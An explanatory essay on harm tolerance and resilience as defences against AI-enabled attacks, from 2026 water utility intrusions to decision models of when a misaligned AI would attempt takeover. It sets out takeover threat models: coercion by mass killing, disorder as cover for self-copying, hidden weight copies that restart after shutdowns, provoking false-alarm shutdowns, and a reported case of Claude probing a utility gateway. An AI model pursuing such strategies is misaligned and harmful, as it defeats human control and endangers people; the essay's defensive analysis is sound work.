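# Resilience and harm tolerance as an alternative to preventing every AI-enabled attack

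## What harm tolerance means and how it differs from prevention

Harm tolerance means accepting that some attacks will succeed and trying to keep their results survivable and reversible. Prevention means stopping attacks before they are attempted or before they succeed. Societies have long used both against floods, epidemics and war. AI risk researchers took up harm tolerance more recently, partly because they doubt that anyone can block every attack that AI systems assist or carry out. It is still unclear how useful harm tolerance is when the attacker is itself an AI system.

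Two attacks on water utilities in 2026 show the difference between the strategies. In January, an unknown intruder got into the network of a municipal utility in Mexico, and commercial AI models did much of the work. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (2026) describes the case, which the industrial security firm helped investigate. The intruder relied mainly on Anthropic's model Claude, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a bulletin from the US water sector's information-sharing body. Claude explored the network and, without being told to look for one, singled out a gateway to the utility's operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Claude then tried passwords on the gateway, but none of them worked, so prevention succeeded only at the last barrier.

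Prevention failed in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people. One Monday in late July, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped, and the cause was a cyberattack on more than thirty water systems in the state. Crews took the plant offline, drew on water stored in a local tank, worked the pump by hand and restored the flow in a couple of hours, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026). ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) puts the restart at 90 minutes and adds that the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days, so a repair that took thirty times as long would still have been finished before the water ran out.

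That margin is the simplest form of harm tolerance, and it works only if the stored water lasts longer than the repair takes. It protects better against an outage than against poisoning. The Minnesota attackers also threatened to let untreated groundwater into the pipes, and a tower can't serve as a reserve if it fills with unsafe water before anyone notices.

### Neighbouring ideas

Resilience is a broader term than harm tolerance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Resisting a shock is largely prevention, so a society can count as resilient simply because attacks on it seldom succeed. Harm tolerance is the part of resilience that matters after an attack succeeds.

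Response is what people do while the damage is under way. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found hacked controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, cut them off from the cellular network and ran the equipment by hand. Harm tolerance is mostly the work done years earlier that makes such a response possible, such as installing pumps that a person can operate and making sure staff still know how to operate them.

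Robustness means avoiding failure. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept remote-control technology out of his own system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. That leaves a remote attacker little to exploit. But a robust plant can still tolerate harm poorly if its owners never planned for failure.

Restoring a system does not protect the people who depend on it while it is down. Braham's crew restored the control system from a backup, and the water tower kept supplying the town in the meantime. A patient on a ventilator has no such reserve, so a 90-minute recovery is useless to that patient without a generator.

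Deterrence works by influencing whether an attacker decides to act. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) borrows two forms of it from military strategy: deterrence by denial makes a harmful act harder to carry out, and deterrence by punishment attaches penalties to it. Harm tolerance may also deter attackers if they can see in advance how little they would gain, but unlike deterrence, it remains useful when an attacker goes ahead anyway.

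### Three layers and their product

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg worked out the arithmetic of combining such defences in the most extreme case, human extinction. They argue that a threat must get through three layers before it can cause extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out a long-term recovery. They use "resilience" more narrowly than the *International AI Safety Report* does. Their examples are scattered populations, isolated communities and people with several years of stored food.

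The probability of extinction from a given threat is then a product:

p = c · g · e

Here c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. If, for illustration, c = 0.4, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1, then their product p is 0.02, or 2%. Halving any one of the three reduces p to 1%.

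But subtracting the same amount from each factor changes the risk by different amounts. Taking 0.05 off e halves the risk, while taking it off c only lowers the risk from 2% to 1.75%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with their budget. A factor close to 1 is usually a poor candidate. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global whatever anyone does, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, returns diminish in each, so a large enough budget should cover all of them.

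This is a good argument for spending something on harm tolerance, but a weaker guide to how much protection the spending buys, because halving one factor halves the risk only if the other two stay the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between the layers. That omission matters a great deal for a hostile AI, though hardly at all for an asteroid. They classify an AI that kills people to pre-empt interference as an "agency risk", a threat in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everyone and can anticipate the survivors' plans. For example, one intrusion might both disable the communications that a response needs and expose where the emergency supplies are. With c unchanged at 0.4, g might then rise to 0.9 and e to 0.4, making the product 14.4%, about seven times the original figure.

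*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction. In this outcome, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose for good any real influence over civilisation's future. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this need not begin with a disaster. If an AI gained control by persuasion or economic means, there might be no damage for harm tolerance to absorb.

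### From extinction risk to AI policy

Bernardi and colleagues brought a similar scheme into AI policy. They trace a chain from the development of an AI capability, through its diffusion and use, to an initial harm and then to the wider impact. They observe that most work on advanced AI acts on development and diffusion, where developers train models to refuse dangerous requests or restrict who gets access. They call for more work on the rest of the chain, given the capabilities that exist and who has them. Avoidance measures make harmful use less likely, defence measures stop the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy measures limit the wider impact once that harm has happened. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep finding and carrying out such measures as new risks appear.

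Road traffic offers a precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that explains the scheme for general readers, points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving made them rarer. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI policy, because road safety measures had decades to work and crashes, unlike attackers, do not adapt to defences.

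Bernardi and colleagues propose several harm-tolerance measures for attacks on infrastructure, including backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the power grid and rapid repair plans. Their example is a terrorist group using AI, however, and their remedies are weaker for loss of control over AI decision-makers. For that case, they suggest that government agencies could strip harmful AI systems of critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. This assumes that the government would still be able to do so, which may not be true if control has been lost.

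Bengio and colleagues sort measures by the four verbs in their definition of resilience. Stronger log-ins help a society resist cyberattacks, segmented networks with backup systems for critical functions help it absorb them, offline copies of data help it recover, and incident reporting helps it adapt. The two schemes line up roughly as follows, with harm tolerance in the third and fourth rows.

| When the measure acts | Bernardi and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | At a water utility |
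|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attempt | Avoidance | Resist | Controllers off the open internet |
| During the attempt | Defence | Resist | A password that holds |
| While the damage lasts | Remedy | Absorb | Water in the tower, pumps worked by hand |
| During repair | Remedy | Recover | Control software restored from a backup |
| Before the next attack | A new round of risk assessment | Adapt | Replacement of ageing controllers |

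The evidence for this approach is thin. Bengio and colleagues judge current AI resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some practices, such as protocols for handling cyber incidents, are fairly mature, but the report's examples come from shocks that didn't involve AI, and few studies measure how well the same practices work when AI is involved. Resilience in one sector may also not be enough if the sectors it depends on recover slowly. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

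Funders have begun to support resilience work, but unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million in seed grants for projects that safeguard societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on AI resilience. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

### Why prevention alone is in doubt

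Software has always had flaws, but finding them used to be slow, which gave defenders some protection. AI has largely removed that protection. In May 2026, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in widely used software. The company wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A post on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's count for open-source projects, which shows that 1,596 flaws had been disclosed as of 22 May and 97 of them, or about 6%, were known to be patched.

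That count needs some care, partly because the project was only about a month old and maintainers need time to patch. The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), found the low patching figure odd, complained that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check it, and denied that its model was better than others at finding flaws. If Schneier is right about the model, defenders are worse off, since attackers can choose from more than one.

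The US government has reacted by shortening its deadlines for fixing flaws. On 10 June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave civilian federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous ones, down from about two weeks. According to the patching company Automox, the agency's reason is that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw. An office can perhaps meet a three-day deadline, but a water plant often cannot. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify a fix for the small computers that open valves and dose chemicals, that the plant may have to go offline to install it, and that sometimes no fix exists.

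Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders only a little more time. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed ones by some months, and a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Anthropic warns that if developers release such models without safeguards against misuse, cyberattacks could become much more frequent and take much less predictable forms.

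Prevention is still worthwhile. The July attackers seem to have needed no clever discoveries. They targeted controllers that were exposed to the internet with no added protection, some of them still using the factory password. Changing a password is one of the cheapest ways to lower c. The case for harm tolerance rests on the risk that remains after utilities take such inexpensive measures, and on how many of the roughly 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States will not have taken them. Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association compared the attackers to a hurricane that nobody can stop. "So we manage vulnerabilities and consequences," he said.

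### The attacker to assume

The comparison with hurricanes fails first for a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The demanding test for harm tolerance is a single misaligned AI more capable than any human team. Unlike a hurricane, it picks its targets, watches how people defend themselves and changes its plans accordingly.

Neither water attack came from such a system. A person directed the intrusion in Mexico, and US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely behind the one in Minnesota, although the FBI had not publicly named a culprit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In spring 2026 WaterISAC judged that AI-enabled attacks were "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated" but already made common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit. Stronger models have come out since. The assumed attacker is still more capable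 than any in these cases, so Braham's good outcome is weak evidence of how a town would fare against it. Braham's mayor, Nate George, said the attackers were after vulnerable technology and not his town in particular, whereas a more capable attacker could look up how long the town's water tower lasts.

US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a China-linked group that has hidden inside American infrastructure networks for long periods and kept its access in reserve for a possible conflict. A misaligned AI might likewise gain access to backups and emergency systems, then wait before it touches anything that people would notice.

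Defenders have AI tools too. Vanderbilt University, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is developing AI agents that defend water-sector controllers in real time, and the models that find flaws for attackers also find them for defenders. Bernardi and colleagues add that defenders may get access to frontier systems before comparable ones become widely available. That head start is less useful if the attacker is itself the most capable AI system in existence, and AI tools can't replace the water when a tank is empty.

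A misaligned AI may value damage only for the leverage it brings, meaning what an attacker gains from being able to do harm. The attacker can destroy opponents, threaten them or act under cover of the disorder. Human strategists already see a use for disorder. George, who is also an Air Force reservist, described attacks on power grids, street lights and airports as a way to spread panic and distract a government from its own aims overseas.

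## How survivable outcomes reduce an attacker's leverage

The most direct of the three forms of leverage is decisive destruction, in which a misaligned AI kills or disables so many opponents that the rest can't stop it. Coercion relies on the threat of further harm. For example, an AI might black out one city and threaten to do the same to ten more unless a government hands over a data centre. Disorder can also provide cover, because people busy with an emergency may miss other things, such as the AI copying itself to new computers.

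Attackers need very different amounts of damage for different purposes. A two-day blackout won't bring down a government, but it may occupy the government's security staff while it lasts. A food reserve that can feed a country through a failed harvest therefore greatly reduces the leverage of an attacker trying to starve the country, but has almost no effect on the leverage of one that needs only six hours of confusion.

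### When an attack is worth trying

A small decision model shows how defenders can discourage an attack without making a breach any less likely. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at 0, since its developers would shut it down after a failure. Let c stand for the value of staying quiet, which lies somewhere between the two, because the AI may get a better opportunity later or achieve part of what it wants through ordinary work. (This c has nothing to do with the one in the formula for extinction risk.) The AI attacks when its chance of winning exceeds c. To win, it has to get past prevention, and the breach then has to be decisive:

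P(win) = P(breach) × P(breach is decisive)

If half of all attempts get through and 40% of breaches are decisive, the chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. An AI with c = 0.10 attacks, because 0.20 is above c. Suppose society builds up enough reserves and repair capacity that only 10% of breaches are decisive. The chance of winning falls to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the attack is no longer worthwhile, even though breaches are just as likely. To reduce the chance to 0.05 through prevention alone, defenders would have to stop seven attempts in eight instead of one in two.

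An AI with c = 0.03 would attack anyway, but harm tolerance would still lower the chance of a takeover from 20% to 5%. Half of the attempts would still get through and hurt people.

The model is too kind to defenders in one respect: it counts every breach that isn't decisive as a total failure for the attacker. Such a breach may still win the AI some concessions or a few days of cover. If those gains are worth v, and d is the probability that a breach is decisive, then an attack is worth

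P(breach) × [d + (1 − d) × v]

With d = 0.1 and v = 0.2, that comes to 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.18) = 0.14, which is above 0.10, so the AI attacks after all. Reserves that prevent a collapse may fail to deter an attack if society is still easy to frighten or distract.

The attacker also chooses its route. If an attack on the power grid has a 20% chance of winning and an attack on the water supply has a 15% chance, making a grid attack survivable only moves the attack to the water supply. An AI with c = 0.10 refrains from attacking only when its best remaining route has less than a 10% chance of winning.

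The value of c also depends on the AI's chance of winning later. An AI with an 8% chance of winning today would wait if it expected a 15% chance next year, but it might attack now if it expected better defences to reduce its chance to 3%. Slow, well-publicised preparations could therefore bring an attack forward. This risk is a reason to start with measures that take weeks, but it hardly justifies skipping the slower work.

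### Attackers that resilience does not deter

For some AIs, c may be close to zero. In a May 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin argued that a misaligned AI may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success, because developers replace their models so quickly. A model with odd goals can expect a more powerful successor with different goals within months or a few years, and it would lose its opportunity by waiting. Wiblin imagined an AI trying at odds of 1 in 10,000.

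His guest, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, agreed. Older arguments held that a misaligned AI would wait until it was sure of winning. Ord pointed out that they assumed the AI could wait a long time and remain the same coherent entity. He added that some AIs may have smaller ambitions. One that expects to disappear in a couple of weeks might take over its own laboratory for that time and try to give itself a higher reward.

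No realistic amount of harm tolerance can push an attacker's chances below 1 in 10,000, so it won't deter the AI that Wiblin described, though it can still make the attempt fail. But the risk accumulates if every new model brings another attempt. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, unless people use the early failures to improve their defences. Ord doubted that they reliably would. People might find an inept attempt endearing, he said, as if a toddler had tried to deceive them, and if safeguards catch a more serious one, the public may conclude that safeguards always work.

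Developers might do better by raising c. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt observes that an impatient AI, one that cares much less about later gains than immediate ones, has less reason to want a takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon is not necessarily impatient in this sense, since it may care a great deal about what happens afterward. It might still accept a deal if it believed people would keep their side.

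An AI may also misjudge its chances. It acts on its estimate, so an AI that puts its chance of success at 20% when the truth is 5% will attack at c = 0.10. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) suggests that many large attacks in human history, from Pearl Harbor to 9/11 and 7 October, would never have happened if the attackers had been better at calculating the outcome, because the attacks mostly failed to advance their aims. Japan, for example, attacked Pearl Harbor even though the United States could survive the attack.

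Overconfidence is also likely to be more common among AIs that attack than among AIs in general. If many systems have the same 5% chance of success and their estimates scatter around it, only those whose estimates exceed 10% will attack. A more capable AI might estimate its chances more accurately, which would make deterrence work best against the attackers that are hardest to stop by other means.

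A secret stockpile saves lives after an attack but does nothing to discourage one, because even an attacker with good judgment has to know about defences to be deterred by them. Publishing an inventory, however, shows an attacker what to destroy first. Governments could instead reveal how long a country can hold out but conceal where it keeps its supplies, though an AI that can break into government records may find the locations.

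### Threats that need little destruction

If an AI killed 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, to show what it can do, and then ordered everyone else to submit, the attack would fail by the standard of decisive destruction. Nearly all farms, factories and armies would still exist, and humanity has recovered from proportionally worse losses. But the attack might still coerce the survivors into submitting within days.

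Whether a first strike makes governments give in to an AI depends mainly on whether the survivors believe it can do as much harm again. Harm tolerance has some influence over that belief. If the first strike uses a pathogen and people then receive respirators that would cut deaths from a second strike to a tenth, the AI's threat is much weaker. But respirators that arrive three months later don't help a government that has to answer within days. When the AI relies on threats, "decisive" in the decision model means that governments give in, which depends on fear and politics as much as on supplies.

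Coercion also works only if the survivors believe that obeying will keep them safe. An AI that obtains one concession by killing can return for another, and a government that expects endless demands has less reason to grant the first. This is less of an obstacle if the AI asks for something small and irreversible, such as access to a weapons laboratory or a few hours without monitoring. The AI could also make its demand of only one country or of the few engineers who run a data centre, and stockpiles that protect a whole population do little for an engineer whose family has been threatened.

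### Turning impossible recoveries into costly ones

Most writing on loss of control of AI is about preventing it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, asks what people could do afterwards. He uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers cases where nobody controls the AI any longer and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". The "extremely costly" cases require a plan to contain the AI, remove it and recover. No such plan helps in the "impossible" cases, so people have to change the conditions in advance. Gruetzemacher claims that resilience can move some cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly".

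He argues first that an AI needs data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity to function on a global scale. As long as people can cut it off from these, they can contain it at some loss. This is the strongest part of his argument, although a single region may have enough of these resources for an AI to survive there.

Gruetzemacher then argues that defenders can rely on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence overcomes, so they don't have to outwit a superintelligent AI. One of his examples is a robot whose hardware stops it from working unless it regularly receives cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure under human control. Another is to give every large power plant a physical shutdown switch that no cyberattack can bypass. Two people would have to prove their identities on site to restart the plant. An AI facing such controls would have to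 fall back on less certain methods, such as persuading the people who hold the keys.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a mathematical limit to a working control. Gruetzemacher assumes in his examples that systems secure today would also withstand a superintelligent AI. He wants experts to list every condition that keeps recovery possible, but a single omission could be enough for an attacker that looks for one. He concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work, and that many of the measures may have limited effect unless countries adopt them worldwide. For example, a factory in a country that hasn't adopted the rule would supply robots that lack the check.

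Some of what he calls resilience is prevention in the sense used here, because it is meant to close routes of attack. The power switch is closer to harm tolerance. It is useful after the AI has broken into the plant's computers, when the switch may let people reverse a breach that would otherwise be decisive.

### Making a shutdown bearable

Gruetzemacher's other claim is about shutdown measures, which means switching off networks, data centres or power to stop an out-of-control AI. He sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure responders have to sacrifice.

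| Class | What the authorities restrict | Typical measures against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Part of the critical infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters, cutting network links |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Shutting down power and production |

For accidents, such as a runaway interaction between trading systems, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against a hostile AI, he prefers deliberate escalation, in which people keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

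A Class 2 shutdown would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that leaders order one only when the incident threatens to cause roughly as much damage as the shutdown would. An AI that understands this can expect leaders to hesitate, which makes the threat of a shutdown less credible. If people had enough food, medicine and backup power to survive a shutdown, leaders would be more willing to order one, so the threat would be more credible and the AI would have to plan for it.

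This is the most original argument for harm tolerance in the literature on hostile AI, because the reserves are valuable for what they let people do to the attacker. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable computers. Under his rule, leaders can order a shutdown sooner if it would do less harm, perhaps during that period.

The argument needs one more premise, which is that the shutdown works. Suppose an AI has already broken out and will win unless people stop it with a shutdown. Its chance of winning is then

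1 − P(leaders order a shutdown) × P(the shutdown works)

If a shutdown works 75% of the time, raising the probability that it is ordered from 20% to 80% lowers the AI's chance of avoiding shutdown from 85% to 40%. If a shutdown works only 20% of the time, the same increase lowers that chance from 96% to 84%.

The lower figure may be closer to the truth once an AI has spread around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) studied drastic measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against such an AI, and that the most drastic ones would do severe collateral damage. He called for coordination before any crisis and judged that the lack of good countermeasures makes prevention the top priority. Vermeer didn't study more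 local measures, so his conclusions don't cover an AI that is still in one data centre.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a war game in Washington whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. After an AI openly went rogue, the players unplugged all the servers internationally. They took a few months to lock everything down properly, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. Their verdict is an informed opinion about an imaginary AI, but the delay that defeated them is plausible.

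Gruetzemacher takes seriously the possibility of hidden copies. An AI might split its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, among many consumer devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when it finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their measures. He notes that one sure remedy is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but keeping networks disconnected until people have replaced the equipment. How long a society could live like that depends on its reserves and on how much it can do without computers, and as with Braham's water tower, the supplies have to last until the repair is finished.

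Making shutdowns easier to order also creates a danger. An AI that wants disorder as cover could try to provoke a shutdown with a false alarm, so that the authorities cause the disorder themselves. Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political authority before a Class 2 shutdown, but admits that reaching such confidence may take time. Better reserves reduce the harm from a false alarm, but they don't make one less likely.

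He expects the two kinds of resilience together to deter hostile systems by making a takeover harder to plan. But he says an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may take significant risks even after people have closed the easiest routes to takeover. Wiblin and Ord identified the same limit on deterrence.

### How damage grows with effort

All of this assumes that defenders can keep a large share of breaches from being decisive. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gives a general reason to think they can. He argues that the harm a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are so much stronger. He likewise thinks humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence if defenders have far more intelligence than it does, measured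 roughly by computing power. He accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals could destroy humanity if it wanted to. The attacker considered here is uncomfortably close to that exception, because it may be the most capable AI in existence, even if defenders have others.

Barak adds that the effort an attack requires may rise faster than the damage it does. He thinks killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He expects damage to rise with effort along an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top, so killing the last few per cent of humanity would be extremely hard.

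In the discussion under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Greenblatt questioned whether the rarity of large terrorist attacks shows that killing more people gets disproportionately harder. He wrote that such attacks might be rare because terrorists gain little from additional deaths. He and Barak then argued about mirror bacteria, a hypothetical engineered threat. Barak thought that 5,000 biologists working on defence would have a good chance against 50 working on attack. Greenblatt thought that, for some period of technological development, stopping an attack meant to kill 90% of people might take well over a hundred times the attacker's effort.

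Barak and Greenblatt also disagreed about how steeply the difficulty of an attack rises at the highest death tolls. Barak guessed that killing 99% of people would be about ten times as hard as killing 90%, or more. Greenblatt guessed that it would be about twice as hard, and he doubted that the answer mattered much, because a takeover might require killing 90% or fewer. He also described how a small attacker could win by destroying most of its adversaries. If an AI controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its adversaries, the survivors are left with about 0.05%, half as much as the AI, which can then outgrow them. Barak agreed that a 90% death toll was not very reassuring and said that he had been making a general point about how difficulty rises with the death toll.

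Neither man offered data for his multiplier, but Greenblatt has the stronger argument on takeover. If deaths level off at 95%, humanity avoids extinction, but an AI could still win by killing 40% or by frightening people with 1%. Such an AI loses leverage when governments, armies and power stations can keep working after moderate losses. A shelter that preserves a few thousand survivors matters only at much higher death tolls.

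In the *Notes*, Greenblatt later estimates deaths during a takeover separately from deaths after it. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people die on average and extinction is about 25% likely. Many of those deaths would be a by-product of rapid industrial expansion after the AIs had won, when a food reserve would be of little use. The takeover itself could kill most people or almost no one. A weaker AI would probably have to kill more people because it has fewer other ways to secure its position. Harm tolerance should therefore reduce weaker attackers' leverage the most. The replacement problem makes those attackers more likely to strike early.

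Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with less in between. He argues that an AI is unlikely to kill people gradually and incidentally as its industry expands, because they would fight back. If he is right, there are few cases where a country loses a third of its people and the outcome then depends on its reserves. However, Greenblatt points out that earlier failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and that measures which don't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce those deaths.

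## Whether redundancy protects against an intelligent adversary

Redundancy means having more than one component or supplier able to do the same job, so a breach that disables one is less likely to be decisive. It works very well against accidents. Suppose a power grid has three control centres, any one of which can run it, and each is out of action 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down together only one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

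Real components are rarely that independent. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. This is a common-cause failure, the loss of several supposedly independent components through one shared weakness. Reliability engineers often estimate it with the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into a share β that takes down every component at once and a remainder that strikes each one separately. For three components that each fail with probability p,

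P(all down) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than a millionth. All three centres are therefore down about one time in a thousand, which is a thousand times worse than the first estimate. The first term doesn't depend on the number of centres. With only two, both would be down about one time in 925, so adding a fourth or even a tenth would barely help. Spending the money on finding and removing shared causes would do more good.

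### When someone looks for the shared weakness

The factor β measures how often chance triggers a shared cause of failure. An attacker triggers it deliberately, so a flaw that would cause an accident once in a century can be as useful to them as one that causes trouble every week. The protection from redundancy then depends on how likely the attacker is to find a weakness that works on all three centres.

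If three centres run identical software, one exploit is enough to compromise them all, so an attacker with a 50% chance of finding one in the time available has a 50% chance of compromising all three. If the centres run different systems with no flaw in common, the attacker needs three separate exploits. With an independent 50% chance of finding each, its chance of compromising all three falls to 12.5%. If there is also a 20% chance that it finds a flaw common to all three, the total rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%.

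Using different designs therefore helps only to the extent that they don't share weaknesses, and it helps less against a stronger attacker. An AI with a 90% chance of defeating each design would still defeat all three of a set of unrelated designs 73% of the time. The attacker has to do separate work for each design, but that may not be much of an obstacle for an AI that can run many copies of itself in parallel.

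Spare systems also give an attacker more ways in. If a power grid has three control centres with different designs, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of breaking into each, the attacker has an 87.5% chance of breaking into at least one. That may be harmless if the attacker can only switch that centre off, because the other two take over, but not if any one centre can open circuit breakers across the grid.

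### Networks under failure and attack

The same contrast between accident and attack appears in networks. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), simulated two networks with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links. In the other, a "scale-free" network, most nodes had very few links and a handful of hubs had a great many. They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

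Randomly removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes left the average path length unchanged, because nearly all the lost nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. Albert and colleagues then ran the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes made no difference, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* similarly reports that an attack on 2% of the nodes halved the network's efficiency.

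The network without hubs deteriorated about as much when nodes were removed at random as when the most connected were removed first, so an attacker gained almost nothing from knowing the layout. Planners can get that property by spreading traffic more evenly, but routes will be longer on ordinary days. The simulations leave out how much traffic each link can carry, and each node on the Internet map is a provider's whole network, which seldom disappears at once. So the percentages are a poor guide to how many sites an attacker would need to hit. A more robust finding is that years of good service under random faults are little evidence of how a network will perform under attack.

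Networks also depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which every node relies on one partner in the other. Removing some nodes from the first network makes their partners in the second fail too. This cuts other nodes off from the main body of the second network, so they fail and take their own partners with them. The failures continue until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left.

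A single randomly connected network stays in one large piece as long as its surviving nodes keep more than one link each on average. A coupled pair of such networks needs about 2.46 links per node. If nodes start with four links on average, the single network can lose 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, and the pair only about 39%. The pair also collapses with less warning, because about 31% of its nodes still work just before the threshold and almost none do just past it.

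Hubs make coupled networks weaker even against random failure, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner. Buldyrev and colleagues removed nodes at random, so a deliberate attacker would presumably need to remove fewer. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) gives an example in which the failure of one power station eventually blacks out more than half of a system.

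The model's harshest assumption is that a node fails as soon as its partner does. A control room with batteries doesn't fail as soon as it loses power, and neither does a pump that staff can work by hand. These measures help because they break the dependency, which adding another control room on the same electricity supply would not do.

### Programs that make the same mistakes

For software, the obvious way to avoid a shared flaw is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output is used. The method assumes that separate teams make separate mistakes, and Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before it was run on a million random ones.

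Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, and the one with the most experience of real-time systems made several.

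Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Proponents of the method objected so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later experiment, with better training and a stable specification, produced far fewer joint failures. The overlap in failures therefore varies, but a buyer can't assume it is small. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that testing can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

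AI has made extra versions easy to produce, so the question has come up again. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs, written in different languages by different companies' models, had computed the wrong circle around three points.

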